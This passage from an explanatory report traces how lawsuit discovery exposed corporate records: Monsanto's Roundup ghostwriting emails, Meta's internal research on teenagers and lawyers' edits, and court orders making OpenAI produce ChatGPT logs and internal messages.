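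In late 2026 the plan is in force, but Richard Sackler and his wife, Lin Gao, are fighting parts of it. On October 9, *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported a ruling that members of the family had broken the settlement's terms by contesting ownership of a Connecticut property in other courts. On October 28, Judge Sean Lane refused to stop the sale of the couple's Greenwich mansion, which is meant to help pay for the settlement, and did not rule out evicting them. Law360's *Bitter Pill* reported that trustees in the case have said Sackler won't move out.

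## Roundup: the Monsanto Papers

Scientists still disagree about whether Roundup, the weedkiller that Monsanto began selling in 1974, causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. In Purdue's case, nobody doubted that OxyContin was addictive by the time judges unsealed the company's files. The people who sued Monsanto had the cancer and blamed it on years of spraying Roundup. Their lawyers obtained millions of pages from the company, and the part that became public is known as the Monsanto Papers. Most of the well-known documents are about Monsanto's attempts to influence research and regulators, and only a few are about tests of Roundup.

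### A disputed hazard

Roundup's active ingredient is glyphosate, which blocks an enzyme that plants need and animals lack. Monsanto mixed glyphosate with surfactants, which help the spray spread across leaves. It also sold farmers seeds for crops that survive glyphosate. Americans use about 280 million pounds of glyphosate a year, according to an EPA figure cited in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans* (Nestle, 2026).

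In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reports that IARC based the classification on "limited" evidence of cancer in people, mostly from farm work, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals, and "strong" evidence of damage to DNA and chromosomes in human cells. The EPA has reviewed glyphosate repeatedly and considers it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", according to National Law Review's *SCOTUS*. Most other regulators agree with the EPA.

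IARC and the EPA disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the EPA considers how people use the product. IARC relies on published research, while the EPA also reviews unpublished studies that manufacturers must submit. The largest study of American pesticide users, published in 2018, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A year later, researchers who pooled it with five other studies estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41 percent higher risk. *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) calls the findings inconsistent, and the EPA is now updating its assessment.

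### How the emails got out

Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco oversaw the federal lawsuits as a multidistrict litigation. The plaintiffs attached some of Monsanto's emails to their motions, partly because they wanted to question Jess Rowland, who had led the EPA's committee on glyphosate and cancer. Monsanto asked Chhabria to seal the papers. He complained that the company was trying to seal material that didn't qualify, and he refused to hide relevant documents just because they were embarrassing. The court made a first batch public on March 14, 2017, and the next day Fortune (2017) reported the plaintiffs' accusations of ghostwriting.

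A second batch came out without a ruling from the judge. Under the protective order, Monsanto had a limited time to defend a confidentiality label after the plaintiffs challenged it. The law firm Baum Hedlund, now called Wisner Baum, challenged a group of documents, and Monsanto filed no motion to protect them. *How Corporate and Political Influence Enabled Monsanto to Sell Roundup* (Hahn, 2021) reports that just after midnight on August 1, 2017, Brent Wisner, a lawyer at the firm, told his team to start posting them online. Monsanto said it hadn't needed to file anything and accused the firm of violating the confidentiality order, but reporters already had the documents.

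### What the emails can prove

Two papers from 2018 set out the case against Monsanto. In *The Monsanto Papers*, McHenry (2018) examined 141 of the released documents, while Krimsky and Gillam used both released documents and public records from the EPA and universities. None of the three was neutral. McHenry had worked as a consultant for Baum Hedlund, and Gillam worked for US Right to Know, which campaigns on pesticides and food.

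Both papers accuse Monsanto of ghostwriting, and the best-known evidence is a February 2015 email from William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist who was planning a paper to counter the classification he expected from IARC. He suggested that Monsanto "ghost-write" the sections on toxicity and genetic damage, and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled a review by Williams, Kroes and Munro the same way fifteen years earlier.

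The email was a proposal, so it doesn't show that Monsanto later published a paper this way. Some early press reports were inaccurate. Fortune said the email proposed ghostwriting parts of a 2013 report, but that report had come out two years before Heydens wrote the email.

Krimsky and Gillam also cite a memo in which another Monsanto scientist, David Saltmiras, wrote that he "ghost wrote" a 2015 cancer review by Greim and others. They don't mention that Saltmiras was listed second among the review's authors. He may have written more of it than readers would guess, but they could see that he was involved.

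Their best example is a set of papers from 2016 in which outside experts rejected IARC's conclusion. Monsanto had disclosed that it paid the consulting firm Intertek to organize the work, but the declaration of interests stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. Emails show that Heydens sent Intertek his edits and told it which parts of the draft "should stay" and which "can go". If the emails are authentic, and nobody has shown that they aren't, the declaration was false. In 2018 the journal published an expression of concern and long corrections.

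In 2015 the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal health agency, planned its own review of glyphosate. Monsanto asked EPA officials to help stop or delay it, arguing that it would duplicate the EPA's work. A Monsanto manager told colleagues that Rowland had said he would deserve a medal if he could kill the review. That is one man's account of a phone call, and Rowland could have been joking. A text message from Eric Sachs, a Monsanto scientist, is stronger evidence. He wrote that the company was doing everything it could to avoid "a domestic IARC", so its main worry was evidently the review's result rather than the duplicated work. The agency put its review on hold and did not publish a draft until 2019.

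Krimsky and Gillam conclude that the EPA gave Monsanto preferential treatment. The emails support that conclusion in the case of the delayed review. They are much weaker evidence that Monsanto determined the EPA's view on whether Roundup causes cancer, since the agency had held that view for years and regulators in other countries had reached it too.

### Tests that Monsanto did not run

In November 2003 Donna Farmer, a Monsanto toxicologist, cautioned a colleague against claiming more than the company had tested. "You cannot say that Roundup is not a carcinogen", she wrote in an email, because Monsanto had not done the necessary tests on the finished product. She added that the company could say glyphosate was not a carcinogen, and could infer that there was no reason to believe Roundup caused cancer. Wisner Baum, however, lists the email as a concession that Roundup might be harmful.

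Her email still shows a gap in the testing. At a 2018 trial, Farmer explained that the EPA requires companies to test glyphosate and the surfactants separately, not the mixture, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto defends its internal testing in Roundup cancer trial* (2018). She said those tests had found no link with cancer. The plaintiffs replied that the mixture could be more dangerous than glyphosate alone. Monsanto had followed the rules, but it had sold the mixture for decades without finding out whether that was true.

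The company sometimes avoided research that its advisers or early results suggested it needed. In 1999 it hired James Parry, a British expert on genetic damage, who recommended more tests. Heydens wrote that Monsanto was not going to do the studies Parry suggested and wanted an expert who could influence regulators. The company has said it later ran nearly all of those studies. In the early 2000s it paid a Dutch laboratory, TNO, to measure how much Roundup passes through skin, but dropped the work after early tests on rat skin gave unexpectedly high results. In a deposition posted by Wisner Baum, Farmer said the current estimate of skin absorption was less than one percent.

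### The review of 2000 and its retraction

The review Heydens mentioned appeared in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology in 2000. Its named authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". The paper became one of the most cited on glyphosate, with 614 citations in one major database. The EPA listed it among its references in 2016.

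Other evidence besides Heydens's 2015 recollection points to Monsanto's involvement. According to Wisner Baum's catalogue of the documents, Heydens wrote in June 1999 that he would review the final manuscript, and a month later joked that the writing had given him gray hairs. In a deposition, he called it a "very important" paper for glyphosate. When asked whether he had said he would strangle Williams if Williams wanted to rewrite it, he said he did not recall.

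The emails became public in 2017, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) explains that nobody had complained directly to the editor, Martin van den Berg. In July 2025 the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper. Van den Berg's retraction notice appeared online in late November, although Mealey's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To 'Critical Issues'* (2025) dates it to December 5.

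He gave several reasons. Monsanto employees might have written parts of the paper without credit, and the authors might have received money they did not disclose. They also based their conclusions about cancer only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although they knew other long-term studies existed. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Williams, the only author still alive, did not answer his questions.

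Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said the paper had properly acknowledged the company's help. The acknowledgments thank Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for "many other discussions", but a reader would not learn that the scientists had written any of the text. New York Medical College had looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that Williams had broken its rules on ghostwriting.

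In 2026 *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, called on the journal to reverse its decision. They pointed out that van den Berg had identified no scientific error and that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, which had not released them. Regulators who later saw all the studies reached much the same conclusion as the retracted paper. The 66 signatories include Greim and several people from Dow and Exponent, a consulting firm, but their point about the missing studies is a good one. It doesn't answer the complaint about authorship, because readers had relied on the retracted paper partly because it appeared independent.

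### Did Monsanto know?

In a passage quoted by GMWatch, a site critical of genetically modified crops, McHenry argues that a company confident in its products would not have needed to behave this way. He writes that "it is obvious that there are problems that Monsanto needs to conceal."

This doesn't follow, because a company that believes its product is safe can still want favorable papers if it fears regulators, lawsuits and lost sales. Heydens gave cost as a reason for ghostwriting. His prediction that IARC would classify glyphosate as a possible or probable carcinogen also shows only what he expected IARC to do. Monsanto could not have known that Roundup causes cancer unless it does, and scientists still dispute whether it does.

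The tobacco and Vioxx files contained much more direct evidence. A Reynolds scientist called the case against cigarettes overwhelming, and a Merck statistician counted three times as many deaths on the drug as on placebo. The best-known Monsanto emails include nothing comparable. The plaintiffs' lawyers had millions of pages and every reason to publish such a document, so its absence counts in Monsanto's favor. But the files would not contain results from any study Monsanto declined to run.

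Chhabria drew a similar distinction in 2019, after the first federal trial. He thought Monsanto deserved punishment for attacking people who raised concerns instead of investigating those concerns objectively. But he saw no evidence at trial that the company had known glyphosate caused cancer and concealed it, and said the case differed in this respect from those against the tobacco companies.

*Roundup Litigation Using Discovery to Dissolve Doubt* (2019) argues that discovery can help people judge competing claims when the science is unsettled. The emails are a good reason to give less weight to reviews that Monsanto helped write, but they can't replace a study of whether people who spray Roundup get cancer more often.

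### Juries and the Supreme Court

Chhabria had let the federal cases go to trial even though he considered the evidence linking Roundup to cancer in people rather weak. In the first case, brought by Edwin Hardeman, he had the jury decide whether Roundup had caused his cancer before it heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. The jurors sided with Hardeman on the cause and then on the company's conduct, so they did not need Monsanto's emails to conclude that Roundup had made him ill. They awarded about $80 million, which Chhabria cut to $25 million. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2022.

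Plaintiffs also won the first two state trials, in California. Juries awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, in 2018 and about $2 billion to a married couple in 2019, though judges later reduced both sums drastically. Bayer then began to win more often. By July 2025 it had won 17 of the latest 25 trials by its own count, according to Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS takes closer look at Roundup suits; Bayer encouraged*. However, a Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion in another case.

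The most important case began with a much smaller award of $1.25 million, which a Missouri jury gave John Durnell because Monsanto had not warned him that Roundup could cause cancer. Monsanto argued that federal pesticide law did not allow a state to require such a warning. On January 16, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (Holland & Knight, 2026), and on June 25 it ruled 7–2 for Monsanto.

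The law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Durnell's claim would force Monsanto to add a cancer warning, which the EPA had never required. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed because she thought a cancer warning would not conflict with federal law. She also thought the ruling left Durnell without a remedy.

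The ruling in *Durnell* makes the Monsanto Papers far less useful to plaintiffs, though the Court did not decide whether Roundup causes cancer. Plaintiffs could previously use the emails to argue that Monsanto knew enough to warn people. Now that claim fails even if the company did know, at least where the EPA has evaluated the risk and required no warning. The ruling therefore gives the EPA's judgment more weight in court and makes the emails about Monsanto's contacts with the agency less important.

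Three women took other claims to trial in St. Louis that autumn, arguing that Monsanto had designed Roundup defectively, sold it negligently and committed fraud. The jury unanimously sided with the company on October 29. The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling* reports that Bayer thinks *Durnell* also blocks the design and negligence claims, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers disagree.

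On November 20, 2026, a Missouri judge approved a nationwide class settlement of up to $7.25 billion. dpa-AFX's *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026) reports that Monsanto will pay over up to 21 years and admits no wrongdoing. The settlement covers people exposed to Roundup before February 17, 2026, who already have non-Hodgkin lymphoma or are diagnosed with it within 16 years after the settlement takes effect. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are, according to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*. Some of the patients' lawyers think the payments are too small. Others prefer the settlement because many of their clients could otherwise expect to receive nothing after *Durnell*.

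Bayer had earlier agreed to pay $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion to settle more than 100,000 claims, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). Opponents of the new settlement can still appeal, which would pause further payments.

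## Instagram and Facebook: internal research on teenagers

Monsanto sold Roundup for decades without testing whether the finished mixture caused cancer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could study its products' effects on people far more easily, by surveying tens of thousands of users at a time and matching their answers with records of what they had done in its apps. The case that states, school districts and families brought against Meta was the first large one in which the concealed hazard research consisted of a software company's user studies and experiments.

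Some of this research came out before those lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked hundreds of internal documents, including 2019 surveys about how Instagram made people feel, to Congress and The Wall Street Journal. Meta responded by publishing slides from the research with notes that stressed its limits. One of the researchers complained that the company was "making us sound incompetent".

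Discovery also covered executives' email and the two years after the leak. It uncovered an experiment Meta had stopped after bad early results, and messages in which employees described company lawyers cutting findings from their slides.

Much of this became public in November 2025 through Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages that lawyers filed for six school districts. It quotes fragments of the studies to persuade a judge that the case should go to trial, so readers see the findings that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose, often without the full results.

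### What the surveys found

The brief describes about a dozen studies, including these:

| Year | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Survey of 20,000 US Facebook users, matched with a month of their activity | 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had mild |
| 2019 | Survey of 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | Survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
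| 2021 | Survey of nearly 250,000 users | 8.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram in the past week |
| 2023 | Study following 4,000 US teenagers over a school year | In early results, 28% had trouble controlling their use |

Meta published only part of the 2018 result. An email to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, included both the mild and the severe figures, but the published paper gave 3.1 percent as an upper bound for problematic use. Previn Warren, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, called this "a lie", according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers*. The figure is accurate if only severe problems count, and many people with a mildly annoying Facebook habit come to no harm, but readers needed the other figure to decide for themselves whether milder problems should count.

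Meta had rewritten its questions by 2019, so the 12.5 percent found that year doesn't mean that the problem had quadrupled. Its new definition covered people who felt guilty or out of control, and who also said that Facebook harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, "very often" or "all the time".

In the survey, researchers asked teenagers who had various bad feelings whether the feelings had started on Instagram. Forty-one percent of those who felt unattractive said yes, as did 6 percent of those who had wanted to kill themselves. The answers are alarming, but teenagers can't know how they would have felt without Instagram. To weigh the one in five who felt worse, a reader would also need to know how many felt better.

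Meta's internal evidence was mixed. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the companies, lists exhibits in *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026). One of them, a February 2018 document about young users, reported that people who used Facebook more had lower well-being, but that the relationship reversed when researchers followed people over time.

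### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta planned an experiment called Project Mercury with Nielsen, a survey firm. It would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a second group carried on as usual. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them afterwards would probably be due to stopping, so the experiment could separate cause from coincidence better than a survey alone. The researchers planned to combine surveys with data from the apps and from people's phones, and they thought their design was much better than those of outside studies.

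In a Meta pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off the project. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that Meta internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta has since said that it stopped because the study's method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

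The flaw is real. Merck could give half its patients a placebo, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read for years that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta's researchers must have known this when they designed the study, and the same flaw would have applied to a favorable pilot result. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

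The pilot is still weak evidence about teenagers. It tested Facebook rather than Instagram, and the brief omits the number of participants, their ages, and the size of the effect. A month-long study might have settled some of this.

In December 2020, three months after the pilot results, Meta answered "No" to a written Senate question asking whether it could determine if teenage girls who used Facebook more showed more signs of depression. The plaintiffs call this a lie. Meta could say that the pilot had not looked specifically at teenage girls, but it did not tell the senators in its answer that it had just stopped an experiment on Facebook and depression.

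### What teenagers saw

Meta regularly publishes estimates of how much content on its platforms breaks its rules. One report gave an upper limit of 0.05 percent for suicide and self-harm content. The plaintiffs contrast this with the 2021 survey, in which 6.7 percent of all respondents had seen such content in a given week.

The two figures can both be right. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, and such posts are spread evenly, someone who sees 140 posts in a week has about a 7 percent chance of seeing at least one. The survey also relied on users' own descriptions, which might include posts that Meta allows. But a parent deciding whether to let a 13-year-old join Instagram would want to know how likely the child is to see self-harm. A former employee testified that the company's public data gave a "deliberately incomplete picture".

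Discovery also forced Meta to explain under oath how its software worked. In 2021 Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told the Senate that the company used artificial intelligence to find and remove content promoting eating disorders. In written answers to the plaintiffs, Meta admitted that the software never deleted this content automatically, at any confidence level. It did automatically delete images glorifying self-harm, but only when its confidence was at least 94 percent. Human reviewers could still remove the eating disorder content the software found, so Davis's statement wasn't necessarily false, but it made the system sound more automatic than it was.

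The plaintiffs had to fight for usable data as well as documents. In February 2026, a judge ordered Meta to supply updated figures for time spent on its apps after the states argued that the company had skewed the earlier ones downward, according to *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026).

### "A paper trail"

In July 2023 a team at Instagram was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, who runs the app, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. The team reported in the slides that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. At least six company lawyers edited the slides and removed these figures, according to MLex (2026). The lawyers also changed "are worried about" to "care deeply" in a statement about how teenagers and parents feel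 about social media.

The team discussed the edits in a chat. Meagan Palatino, one of its members, guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction to make sure nothing in the slides created "litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or Eulenstein. Another colleague said the aim was to avoid more "facebook files", the Journal's name for its articles on Haugen's leak.

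Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, later testified that when the lawyers removed something from the beginning of the slides, his team made sure to put it in later on. He said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram introduced in 2024. If he is right, Mosseri learned enough to act. Mosseri testified that the chat was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information.

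### Four documents, three judges

The District of Columbia sued Meta in its local court in October 2023. In 2025 the District's lawyers told Meta that four of the documents it had produced seemed to contain legal advice. Meta took them back, claiming attorney-client privilege, and the District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not withdraw them.

Williams read the documents, which were written between November 2022 and July 2023. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about teenagers' "developmental vulnerability" because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth, about a presentation to executives on harmful content, is almost certainly the Instagram chat, because it has the same date and describes the same kind of advice.

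In D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued October 23, 2025, Williams first assumed that the documents were privileged. She rejected the argument that Meta had given up its privilege when Clegg publicly denied that it hid unwelcome research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, which in the District also covers other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice, given after the federal multidistrict litigation began, to obscure its liability in that litigation. Williams ruled on four documents that she had read herself, based on evidence that Meta was hiding facts from a court. Judge Fitzpatrick's earlier ruling in Minnesota covered whole categories of tobacco documents and relied on evidence that the companies had deceived the public.

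The judge did not decide whether Meta had followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta as saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reports that the judge refused Meta's request to reconsider and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in describing the documents.

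Also in January 2026, the judge overseeing discovery in the federal litigation reached the opposite conclusion. Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that he found the crime-fraud exception did not apply to Meta documents about research on young users. The title of his order also refers to four documents, evidently the same ones.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed Williams's ruling in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, arguing that the ruling would expose routine legal advice. Corporate lawyers do often tell employees to write carefully, and the brief cites a guide for lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". But advice to block a study goes well beyond advice on wording, and a company that fears its own findings may stop doing the research.

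On July 16, 2026, the District's appeals court refused to overturn the ruling (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the court held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error" and did not endorse her reasoning.

The states tried again in the federal litigation, this time alleging spoliation, the destruction of evidence that Meta had a duty to keep. According to a June order quoted in Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026), courts do not protect legal advice to destroy evidence. But the magistrate judge gave the states only more versions of the slides and let Meta withhold the lawyers' messages, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The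 fact that older versions still existed somewhat supports Meta's claim that it had destroyed nothing.

On August 25, 2026, during a trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the whole litigation, ruled that Meta had wrongly redacted parts of the chat, since the lawyers had been giving business advice rather than legal advice. This ruling did not require her to find a crime or a fraud. The states received the full chat that day and showed it to the jury.

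### The trials of 2026

The first trial began in Los Angeles state court, with jury selection in January. The plaintiff said addiction to social media had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled on undisclosed terms, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. Dinzeo (2026), in *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*, describes a "steady drip" of Meta's documents reaching the jury in February. Meta also stood trial that year in New Mexico and Tennessee. Many of the documents the states later used, including the 2023 chat, had not come up in any of these trials.

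Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in federal court, accusing it of deceiving the public about its platforms' safety and of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to rule for it without a trial. It argued that the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction, that the science was uncertain, and that some employees' beliefs did not show what its executives knew.

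On June 29, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to grant summary judgment (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Mosseri had told Congress in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive". The judge compared this with a 2019 presentation that called addiction "common" on Instagram, emails to executives about problematic use, and a chat in which a researcher wrote "IG is a drug". The chat shows only what one employee thought. The judge ruled that the dispute should go to trial and did not decide whether Instagram is addictive. She also refused to seal material quoted in her order if the parties' only reason for secrecy was that it was confidential or proprietary.

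Meta then tried to stop the trial by appealing under Section 230, a federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what users post. An appeals court dismissed the appeal on August 10 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt*, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland the following week. A jury heard the evidence, but only to advise Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide the facts herself.

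Arturo Béjar, who had led a safety team at Facebook and later advised Instagram, was one of the main witnesses. In October 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg that 51 percent of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. According to the school districts' brief, Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar had also deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that the judge let him testify but said she might tell jurors they could hold the deletions against the states' case.

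Meta's lawyers responded to the states' documents with other documents from the company's files. In one 2023 email, the Instagram team told Mosseri that it was looking beyond what regulators required and deciding where the company should lead. In a blog post that January, Meta had said the lawsuits oversimplified teenagers' mental health problems.

### The settlement and what remains

Meta and the states settled on August 26, the day after the jury saw the chat. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years but still denies the states' claims. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the company made a profit of about $16 billion in the previous quarter. At that rate, the full sum would equal about ten days' profit a year. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal, which also resolves other states' claims, within hours.

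The main changes for users under 18 are:

- a default time limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which also only a parent can lift
- no display of the number of likes on their posts
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalized

If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the time limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can talk to the attorneys general, though the terms NPR lists do not include publishing internal documents. A court order also bars Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

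Thousands of lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies remain, many from families whose children died or became ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers still have to deal with Meta's privilege claims. In March 2026 the plaintiffs complained that Meta had dropped its privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents and produced them months after the discovery deadline (Atkins, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, 2026). In August Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta could not use privilege to stop a former researcher from testifying that lawyers had interfered with his work, although she questioned whether that work was relevant (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026).

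On September 2 the families' lawyers asked the judge to appoint a special master to check Meta's privilege claims, as Gehan had done for the tobacco papers in Minnesota. Law360's *In re*, a running list of headlines about the litigation, reports that they said Meta could not be trusted to check the claims itself. They cited the judge's description of some of Meta's redactions as "entirely inappropriate".

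## OpenAI and other AI developers: what courts have ordered them to hand over

The lawyers suing Meta asked for research on teenagers because their case was about harm to teenagers. The largest discovery fights with AI developers so far have been about copyright. Authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for training its models on their work without permission, so they have little reason to request research on whether ChatGPT makes people ill. But judges in these cases have had to decide how to treat records that hardly any company kept before, such as millions of chatbot conversations. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide may need some of the same records.

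In April 2025 the copyright suits became a multidistrict litigation (MDL) in New York, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Judge Sidney Stein oversees the litigation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and either side can ask Stein to overturn her rulings.

### Conversation logs

OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered. Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the newspapers suing OpenAI asked for 120 million of them. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the newspapers agreed. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the conversations the search found.

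OpenAI argued that the other conversations were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade its users' privacy. Wang rejected both arguments in November, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI's defense is fair use, which permits some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying hurts the market for the original. A conversation that contains nothing from The New York Times can still help show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the paper.

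Stein accepted that users had a "sincere" interest in privacy, but he thought the court had protected it well enough. The sample was a tiny share of the logs, OpenAI would strip out identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the plaintiffs could use what remained. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given the company their words voluntarily. Lee doubts that removing identifying details always works, because it depends on what people tell the chatbot. Someone who describes their illness, job and small town may be easy to recognize without a name.

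On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits. The two sides first had to work out how to protect users' identities. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs would make the copying look rarer than it had been. Someone suing over a dangerous answer would also want old logs, since the developer may have fixed the problem after the injury.

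None of this makes the conversations public. The plaintiffs' experts will study them, and outsiders may later read some statistics in a court filing. But the protective order probably bars the experts from using the 20 million logs to research how ChatGPT talks to suicidal people.

### Messages, lawyers and a journal

OpenAI has also tried to withhold internal messages as confidential legal advice. On October 1, 2025, Wang found that most of the disputed messages did not qualify. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that they included emails and posts on Slack, a workplace chat service. In them, employees discussed how OpenAI trained its models, how it might collect more books, and its deletion of data from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

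The plaintiffs also wanted what OpenAI's lawyers had written about the deletion. On November 24 Wang ordered the company to hand over all its in-house lawyers' communications about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She wrote that they were "likely probative of willfulness". Courts can award up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, so the reasons for the deletion could greatly affect how much OpenAI has to pay.

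Evidence doesn't lose its privilege just because it would help the other side. A family suing over a chatbot therefore couldn't use this ruling to demand everything OpenAI's lawyers had written about safety. But people who seek punitive damages usually have to show that a company knew of a danger or ignored it, so if lawyers helped decide to release a model, the two sides will probably have the same argument over the lawyers' messages.

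Wang's March order also covered portions of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The journal had come to light in a separate lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found the company. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reports that in May the copyright plaintiffs also won access to the testimony three executives had given before Musk's trial. In March 2025 a California magistrate judge ruled that Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI employee who now runs its competitor Anthropic, had to testify in the authors' suit, Law360 reported.

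A company has to prepare the person it chooses to testify on its behalf, and Wang found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness, Vinnie Monaco. She wrote that his answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She did not decide in that order whether to penalize the company.

The order on the 20 million logs is the strongest of these rulings because the district judge, Stein, has upheld it. The magistrate judge's other orders are weaker precedents because Stein may disagree with them. None of these orders makes OpenAI's messages public.

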